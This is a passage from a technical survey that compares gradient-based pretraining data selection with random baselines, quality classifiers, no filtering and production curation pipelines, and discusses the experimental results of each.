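| Selective backprop | 2.18 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 2.23 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 2.16 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 2.19 | 77.2 |

For the last two columns, Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent on selection and gave each method as many steps as ordinary training completes in 12 hours. Selection still made almost no difference, so its overhead was not the only problem. This is little evidence about whether gradient scores choose better data, but it shows why gradient-based methods need the same test. Fan and Jaggi cite the result as their reason for comparing methods at equal GPU-hours.

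The learning-rate schedule can also distort a comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and much of the improvement comes then. If a faster method has finished its schedule while ordinary training is only partway through, it looks better than it is. Kaddour and colleagues avoided this by giving every method a schedule that ended with its budget. The GPU-hour comparison by Fan and Jaggi may make OPUS look worse than it is, since uniform sampling had finished its schedule while OPUS had completed only 15% of its steps, presumably at close to the full learning rate.

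### Random selection from large pools

Random selection is a harder baseline to beat when the pool is large and varied. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods. Each method selected 10,000 examples from each of two large collections of instructions and conversations, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million examples) and WildChat (about 440,000 in English). They fine-tuned two models on each selection and compared the results with those from five random selections.

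No method consistently beat random selection by more than a point. LESS, the only gradient method tested, scored below the worst of the five random selections in three of the four settings. On OpenHermes with Qwen2-7B, for example, LESS averaged 55.5%, while random selection averaged 57.0% to 59.3%.

LESS had an important disadvantage in this test because its reference set was 1,000 random examples from the pool, much like the even sample of FineWeb that gave Fan and Jaggi no gain. The significance tests in Xia and colleagues are also weak because they appear to pool scores from tasks on which accuracy ranges from about 30% to over 80%. Such large differences between tasks would hide a steady gain of two points.

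Lack of variety in the selected examples explains part of the failure. When Xia and colleagues took high-scoring examples from each cluster of OpenHermes, LESS improved by 0.9 points with Qwen2-7B and 0.5 with Llama3-8B. The same change improved a method that picks examples with a high loss by 3.2 and 4.9 points, respectively.

A smaller experiment shows how a study without a random baseline can mislead. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes selecting the 15,607 best-structured reasoning examples from a pool of 62,562. Its researchers had predicted that these would beat a random subset of the same size by more than two points. The selected examples gave 69.5%, the random ones 69.0%, and the whole pool 69.5%. Without the random subset, the selection method would have seemed to be the reason a quarter of the data could match the whole pool.

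Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found a method that beat random selection. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million. Several methods got worse with the larger pool. The score for one that ranks examples by a ratio of losses fell from 38.7% to 35.8%, while random selection stayed near 41%. The best method was RDS+, which compares averages of the model's internal states. Its score rose from 46.4% to 50.5%. LESS scored 44.2% on the smaller pool, above random selection but below RDS+. The researchers did not run it on the larger pool because it would have taken too much compute.

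The benefit of RDS+ also depends on how much data it selects. Scoring an example is usually estimated to take a third of the compute of training on it once. Scoring 5.8 million examples therefore takes nearly 100 times as much compute as training on 10,000 of them for two epochs, but only about 40% as much as training on 2.5 million for two epochs. When Ivison and colleagues counted the compute used for selection, RDS+ beat random selection by about two points while using less compute, but only when it selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

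### How far the methods agree

If different scoring methods measure the same thing, they should rank the same documents highly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap.

Researchers ranked 1,000 documents per model by their relevance to a test example. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings had almost no correlation. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Only predictions between methods of the same kind were consistently more than 75% accurate. Across kinds, only word-based and embedding-based methods predicted each other with more than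 65% accuracy.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking, which would explain why very different scores often lead to similar benchmark results. Their pairwise test doesn't establish this, because it fits a separate weight for each test example and the weight can be negative. A method that exactly reversed another's ranking would therefore count as predicting it perfectly. That may explain why scores corrected with the Hessian predicted the pairwise order of plain gradient scores well but had almost no average correlation with them. The two methods could agree on some test examples and reverse each other on others. When used to select data, a reversed ranking would keep the documents that the other method rejects.

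A simpler explanation for similar benchmark results is that many selections of reasonable text are about equally good. The comparison can't show whether this is true, because it didn't measure which rankings were right.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers rarely have the compute to compare data choices on a full-sized model, so they train small ones and assume that the best dataset for those will also be best for the large model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking can change even when the model stays the same. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM and on a version with more duplicates removed. DCLM gave better results than the other version at one learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

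The one-step approximation leaves out a curvature term that grows with the square of the learning rate, which may explain why the ranking of two datasets can change with the learning rate. For example, if the fall in loss at learning rate $\alpha$ is $3\alpha - 10\alpha^2$ for dataset A and $2\alpha - \alpha^2$ for dataset B, then A is better at a learning rate of 0.01 (0.029 against 0.020), but B is better at 0.2 (0.36 against 0.20).

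The researchers then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the ranking with that of larger models, whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation with GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. Much lower rates raised it above 0.92. The researchers recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, even though small models trained this way perform poorly.

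This is encouraging for gradient scores, because at a very low learning rate the ranking depends mostly on alignment with the reference data. But Wang, Wu and colleagues ranked whole datasets, using models of up to one billion parameters, and individual documents are harder to rank because their scores are noisier.

Khaddaj and colleagues found better agreement at ordinary settings. Across ten training sets, the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters were generally highly correlated, even though the small models used 175 times less compute. With 40 million parameters, the correlation was weaker on two of six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The ten training sets included single sources such as Wikipedia, and data that differs this much is probably easier to rank than two versions of the same corpus.

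The largest public comparisons of gradient selection with random selection in pretraining from scratch appear to be those in OPUS, with 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion selected tokens, and DAiSy, with 720 million parameters and 33.6 billion tokens. FineWeb alone has about 450 times as many tokens as DAiSy used. Neither study tested whether the advantage of gradient selection lasts as models grow. Shravan's run with OPUS used a model with 5 billion parameters, but that run alone doesn't show that the selected data was better.

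### The minimum for a convincing test

A convincing test would repeat each run with several random seeds. In Xia and colleagues' experiments with Llama3-8B on OpenHermes, scores from the five random selections had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With that much variation, chance would often produce a gap of 1.3 points between two single runs, slightly more than OPUS's average gain over random selection. Pretraining runs may vary less, but researchers need to measure that variation before interpreting a one-point gain.

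The baselines would include random selection and a good embedding method, and researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each dataset. They would report results at equal tokens and at equal compute, counting all the compute used for selection, including embedding the corpus and training any scorer. If they expect to reuse the embeddings or scorer, they can report the compute for one run and for several.

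They would also report results on tasks and kinds of text that the reference set does not represent, including rare ones, and test the method on naturally occurring noise. The FineWeb lines that Henriksson and colleagues labelled as spam, navigation or clean text could be a starting point if people corrected more of the labels by hand.

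## Comparison with ordinary quality filtering and with no filtering

Almost every developer of a large language model already filters its pretraining data, usually without computing gradients. Gradient scoring has to outperform these filters, which take less compute, or improve on their output. It also has to outperform training on all the data, which is a stronger baseline than it sounds.

### The usual pipeline

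The order of the steps varies, but a pipeline for web text typically looks like this:

1. Extraction turns each page's HTML into plain text and strips out menus and similar clutter.
2. A language identifier picks out pages in the languages the developer wants.
3. Rules discard pages that are very short, repeat themselves or lack common words such as "the" and "with".
4. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
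5. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developer keeps those above a threshold.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* guide follows roughly this sequence and then adds synthetic text.

Ordinary quality filtering keeps very little web text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the DCLM benchmark's pipeline on a sample of Common Crawl. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. All the rules together left 13%, and deduplication and the classifier cut that to 2.1%.

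Filtering rules written for prose can remove too much of other kinds of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of a standard set of rules on the technical web text chosen for training. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion in total, so Beam's developers designed separate filters for each subject.

The classifier needs a small collection of text that the developer considers good, such as encyclopedia articles or well-written answers. A fixed model converts these texts, and an equal number of random web pages, into embeddings. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns to tell the two groups apart. It gives any new page a score between 0 and 1, which developers treat as a measure of quality. The good collection serves much the same purpose as the reference set in gradient scoring,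 but the classifier scores pages without using the model being trained.

### Practical differences from gradient scoring

A classifier runs a small model once on each page. In the short pretraining test by Jiao and colleagues, selecting by gradient cosine took about ten times as much compute as selecting with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. DAiSy narrows the gap, but like many classifiers it has to embed the corpus, and it also has to compute gradients.

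Classifier scores also stay with the corpus, so anyone who downloads FineWeb-Edu benefits from its classifier without running it. A gradient ranking, by contrast, is specific to one model at one point in training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, argues that such rankings have no further use after the run that produces them. It proposes using them to discover which properties of text explain a gain, then building a reusable selector from those properties that needs little compute. It also proposes comparing that selector with simpler ones at equal total compute, including the compute used for discovery. DataRater already does part of this because developers can reuse its scorer, but the scorer doesn't identify the properties behind its scores.

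Gradient-based methods should be better at adapting to the model being trained. A classifier gives a page the same score whatever the model has already learned. The developer can change the threshold for a larger model or a longer run without rescoring any pages, but can't use the scores to tell which pages would still improve this particular model.

Fixed scores are easier to inspect than gradient scores. A developer can read a hundred pages just above the threshold and a hundred just below it to see what the filter removes. With gradient scores, the developer would have to log selections and read samples from many stages of training.

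A classifier that is easy to inspect can still be wrong. In *Pitfalls of Classifier-Based Quality Filtering*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia. About 7% of the documents they evaluated would have passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier only because of the reformatting. Kim and colleagues found that gradients respond strongly to answer format, so both classifier scores and gradient-based scores can reflect format rather than content.

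### What a quality classifier selects

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested whether a classifier finds web pages resembling the good collection, as developers often assume. They built classifiers from several good collections, filtered a large web corpus with each, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. They always kept enough text that none was repeated during training.

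Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With a classifier built from mathematical web pages, however, the strictest setting lowered it, probably because the selected text became too specialised.

The loss on the good collections, however, fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter, for every collection except ARC-Easy. If filtering selected text like the good collection, this loss should have kept falling. For OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (web documents rich in knowledge), the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the good collection than a model trained on unfiltered text.

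The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier gives page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of drawing such a page from the good collection and from the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. A page scores well if it is much more common in the good collection than on the web, even if it is rare in both. In an invented example:

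| Kind of page | Share of the good collection | Share of the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked science question | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 0.98 |
| Encyclopedic explanation | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Forum post | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 45% | 67.9% | 0.66 | 0.40 |

A filter that keeps the top 2.1% of the web selects all the science questions and explanations and nothing else. A model trained on this selection does well on a science benchmark, but it predicts 30% of the good collection badly because its training data contains no forum posts.

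Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by splitting KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. The higher-scoring parts also had embeddings closer to those of ARC-Easy. So the classifier in effect filters the good collection too, dropping the part that looks most like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a method that instead reproduces the good collection's proportions. With OpenOrca as the good collection, this method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark results.

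Another of their experiments is less convincing. They conclude from it that filtered web text can beat the high-quality text it was selected to resemble. They used one classifier to select the top 20% of web text as the high-quality set, then trained a second classifier to recognise that set and kept the top 1%. The model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the high-quality set. Because the high-quality set was itself loosely filtered web text, the experiment may mostly show that a strict filter beats a loose one, which their other results had already shown.

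They also propose a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should be better even at predicting the dirty one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens of some documents, but not for subsets ranked by classifier score. The "quality" that classifiers measure seems to be resemblance to what benchmarks test, and they recommend using classifiers to remove bad text at scale, not to select a tiny top-scoring subset.

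This matters for gradient scoring because it directly favours documents that should lower the reference loss. In Fan and Jaggi's runs, selection also lowered the loss on FineWeb-Edu pages outside the reference set, whereas filtering with a classifier may not lower the loss even on the collection the classifier treats as good. But lowering the reference loss is useful only if the whole reference set is worth imitating. In the invented example, forum posts would make up 30% of the documents used to compute the reference gradient, and selection would probably favour more of them. A developer who doesn't want that has to clean the reference set first. Fan and Jaggi in effect did so by using only pages that a classifier had rated highly.

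### How much noise hurts

The value of any filter depends on how much damage the rejected text would have done. Text with no structure can do little damage. Ru and colleagues mixed random tokens into the training data of models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. When 5% of the data was random, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by about 1%. Some of this increase came from training on less clean text, and the gap shrank when they compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text. The models trained with noise predicted text from arXiv and Wikipedia slightly better than those trained without it.

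They also tested the models' internal features on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy with a linear classifier was 71.2% after clean pretraining and 71.3% after pretraining with 20% random tokens. Noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary lowered the average to 69.8%. The model trained with that noise had a lower loss on clean text than one trained with the same share of uniform noise, so loss doesn't capture all of the harm. The drop in accuracy disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

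Zhang and colleagues found that noisy data can make training collapse. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data collapsed. Some runs with noise did, and the rate rose with the amount of noise and the size of the model. The rate depended far more on depth than on width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters collapsed in 15% of runs when 5% of its training tokens were noise.

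Both results can be true, because the experiments differed in several ways:

- The noise was different. Ru and colleagues drew mostly from the full vocabulary, while the worst collapses came from a pool of just five tokens.
- Ru and colleagues kept noise and clean text apart, and their theory relies on this. If gibberish only ever follows gibberish, a model can learn to predict it without changing what it predicts after real words. In the collapse experiments, the noise sat between the words of real documents, where this separation probably breaks down.
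- One study measured the final loss of models that trained successfully, and the other measured how often training failed. Ru and colleagues trained one model per kind of noise, four in all. Even if each had a 15% chance of collapsing, all four would survive about half the time.

The models in the collapse experiments also lacked a common safeguard that normalises part of the attention calculation, so production models may be more stable. When training does collapse, the largest raw attention scores at step 1,000 can show whether the data is the cause. These scores exceeded about 1,800 in runs destabilised by noise and about 4,000 in runs destabilised by a high learning rate.

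These results do little to support gradient scoring, because random text is the easiest kind of noise to catch without it. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) catches it with little more than token frequencies. Gradient scoring has to justify its extra computation on subtler noise, such as fluent spam, irrelevant pages and wrong facts, and neither of these studies measured how much harm such noise does.

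### The case against filtering

Filtering leaves less data, so a developer with enough compute has to repeat what remains. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed how this repetition can cancel the benefit of filtering in models trained on pictures and captions. Keeping the best 10% of the data helped at first, but by the time the model had seen each filtered example around 32 times, training on the unfiltered data had become better.

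Mohri and colleagues took the same question to its extreme for language models, asking which filter gives the lowest loss when the pool of web text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They took about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of increasing size for longer and longer. They measured the average loss on three cleaner collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks and stories.

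Filtering helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, and four of the five filters looked likely to stay ahead of no filtering however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all five filters.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk documents. Documents of random letter strings hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. Web documents with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as normal text. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together. The shuffled documents were also new text, while the alternative was training again on the old pool.

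The small pool makes filtering look worse than it would in most real runs. The full DCLM pipeline reduces 670 million tokens to about 14 million, which any model will exhaust quickly. Mohri and colleagues therefore also varied the pool size, comparing raw text with text filtered only by the rules. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text gave better results after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten through a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

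Extrapolating to the full 240-trillion-token pool, they estimate that raw text would outperform filtered text at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. By their standard formula of six operations per parameter per token, that much compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters on four passes through the pool. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio they also consider, the model would have 17 trillion parameters and make about 42 passes. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

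Most developers are far from this point, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with suitable training settings, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass through a dataset ten times larger. In small-scale runs for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. Better corpora cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The better corpora also had broader crawls and better text extraction, so the gain isn't all due to filtering. Patel and Han's largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, and they suspect that the advantage shrinks for large models.

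Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They find that when the training data already matches the target, selecting data can help a model reach a given performance sooner but cannot raise the best performance it can reach. Fan and Jaggi gained nothing from an even sample of FineWeb, which fits this finding, although their runs stopped long before any limit on performance.

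The case for no filtering also depends on the model being able to tell bad text from good. Mohri and colleagues prove that a large enough simple linear model can absorb noisy tasks without harm if their inputs are completely distinct. A fluent page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France doesn't meet that condition, and neither does well-written poisoned text. Mohri and colleagues also searched for web documents relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1, which is reassuring about common facts but less so about obscure ones.

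They tested neither data weights nor gradient scores. In principle, their results favor a score that adapts to the model, because text that hurts a small model can help a large one. But the benefit they measured appears only late in training, often after several passes. A one-step score could easily reject text that would have helped later, so short-horizon bias may be a bigger problem here than for ordinary selection.

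### Current practice

The open project Marin uses low-quality text sparingly. Its pipeline, described in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), starts with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removes 2.13 trillion tokens, and filtering for 13-word sequences shared with benchmarks removes another 14 billion.

The pipeline then sorts every document into one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, which gives 200 buckets. The quality thresholds differ for code, prose and mathematics. Marin's developers trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. They use the regression to help decide how often to sample from each bucket when training the large model.

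Like gradient scoring, this method weights data by its measured effect, though much more coarsely. Each small run measures a mixture's effect by the end of training, so the method doesn't need a one-step approximation. But it can't distinguish between documents in the same bucket, and it relies on small models to predict what will suit a large one. With about five runs per bucket, the individual weights are probably uncertain too.

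Developers have also begun to use language models to curate pretraining data. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives a language model a plain-language description of useful training data. The model reads a page's raw HTML and either turns it into training text or discards it. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC from the same web pages. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters had up to 12.9% lower loss per byte when trained on this text than when trained on either alternative.

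Running the curator, a large model, over the whole web would take too much compute, so small models are trained to imitate it. The cascade combines a fast word-based classifier with two models of 26 million and 68 million parameters, and it makes the same filtering decision as the curator in 94.6% of cases. Training on text from the cascade lowered the best loss by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes, and the cascade produced a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The written description is also easier to examine and argue with than a reference gradient.

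Other developers repair text that they would once have thrown away. NVIDIA uses a language model to rephrase low-quality pages, and doesn't apply its filtering rules to pages that its classifiers rate highly. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes refining pages that failed a quality filter, since they still contain useful material. The pipeline in *InfiX-V1* (2026) combines rules and classifiers with a strong model that corrects errors where it can. With repair, a developer can keep a good article without the advertisement attached to it.

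Classifiers can also remove a subject instead of a quality level, for example to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens this way and finds that filtered models improve more slowly with scale on the removed subject than unfiltered ones. But the gap may be easy to close afterwards. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from which a filter had removed nearly all material on the programming language Rust. Its Rust programs compiled 17.6% of the time, against 44.7% for an unfiltered model. After another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the rates were 37.4% and 41.1%.

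### Influence scores at production scale

The clearest case of a released model whose training relied on influence scores is Meta's MobileLLM-R1, a family of small reasoning models. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, used the scores to decide how often to sample from each source in a run of 4.2 trillion tokens. They didn't score the whole corpus:

1. They reduced each source to about 10,000 representative examples, using the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a language model's judgement and deduplication.
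2. They trained separate models on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and saved each at ten points.
3. They estimated the influence of every representative example on the loss in all three areas, giving more weight to later checkpoints.
4. They gave each source a sampling weight based on its examples' combined influence per token.

The resulting mixture gave a lower loss than uniform sampling on code, mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. But the pretraining comparison didn't include a less compute-intensive way of choosing the mixture, so it doesn't establish that influence scores were necessary. The classifier also determined which examples could represent a source.

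In a later stage of training, most examples' influence fell to zero or below. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model had learned what it could from the data. The signal could also have faded, as it does in classifiers once their loss on the reference set is small.

In the successor, *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) moved further from gradients. They trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. They still call the selection influence-based, but the estimator that sets the mixture compares short word sequences in a document with those in a target cluster. A full round of mixing takes about 2,000 CPU hours and requires no model training. They then test each candidate mixture by training a small model on 50 billion tokens. Gradients may still contribute earlier in the pipeline, because some of the quality filters came from influence scores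 computed with small models. The pipeline also keeps the filters already applied to its source datasets, including FineWeb-Edu's.

Apparently no one has publicly reported a large production run that scored individual documents by gradient throughout pretraining. Shravan's 5-billion-parameter run with OPUS comes closest. Leading laboratories publish little about their data, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none of them does this.

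### Gradients on top of a classifier

Gradient scores could still be useful as a second stage, applied to text that has already passed a quality classifier. Few experiments test this. Much of the evidence for gradient selection comes from FineWeb, a dataset cleaned with rules and deduplication but not with a quality classifier.

The best test is probably by Yu and colleagues, who used the already filtered DCLM corpus. With their larger model, filtering again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier did no better than random selection, while MATES and Group-MATES did slightly better. Measured influence therefore seems to capture something that another classifier missed, although MATES measures the actual effect of a training step, not a gradient inner product.

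OPUS also beat the alternatives on FineWeb-Edu, but much of its lead came from a single unreliable benchmark. In a short test by Jiao and colleagues, however, the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone did slightly better than gradient cosine on FineWeb. None of these experiments used a model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and none started from text curated by a language model, where gradient-based selection may help even less.
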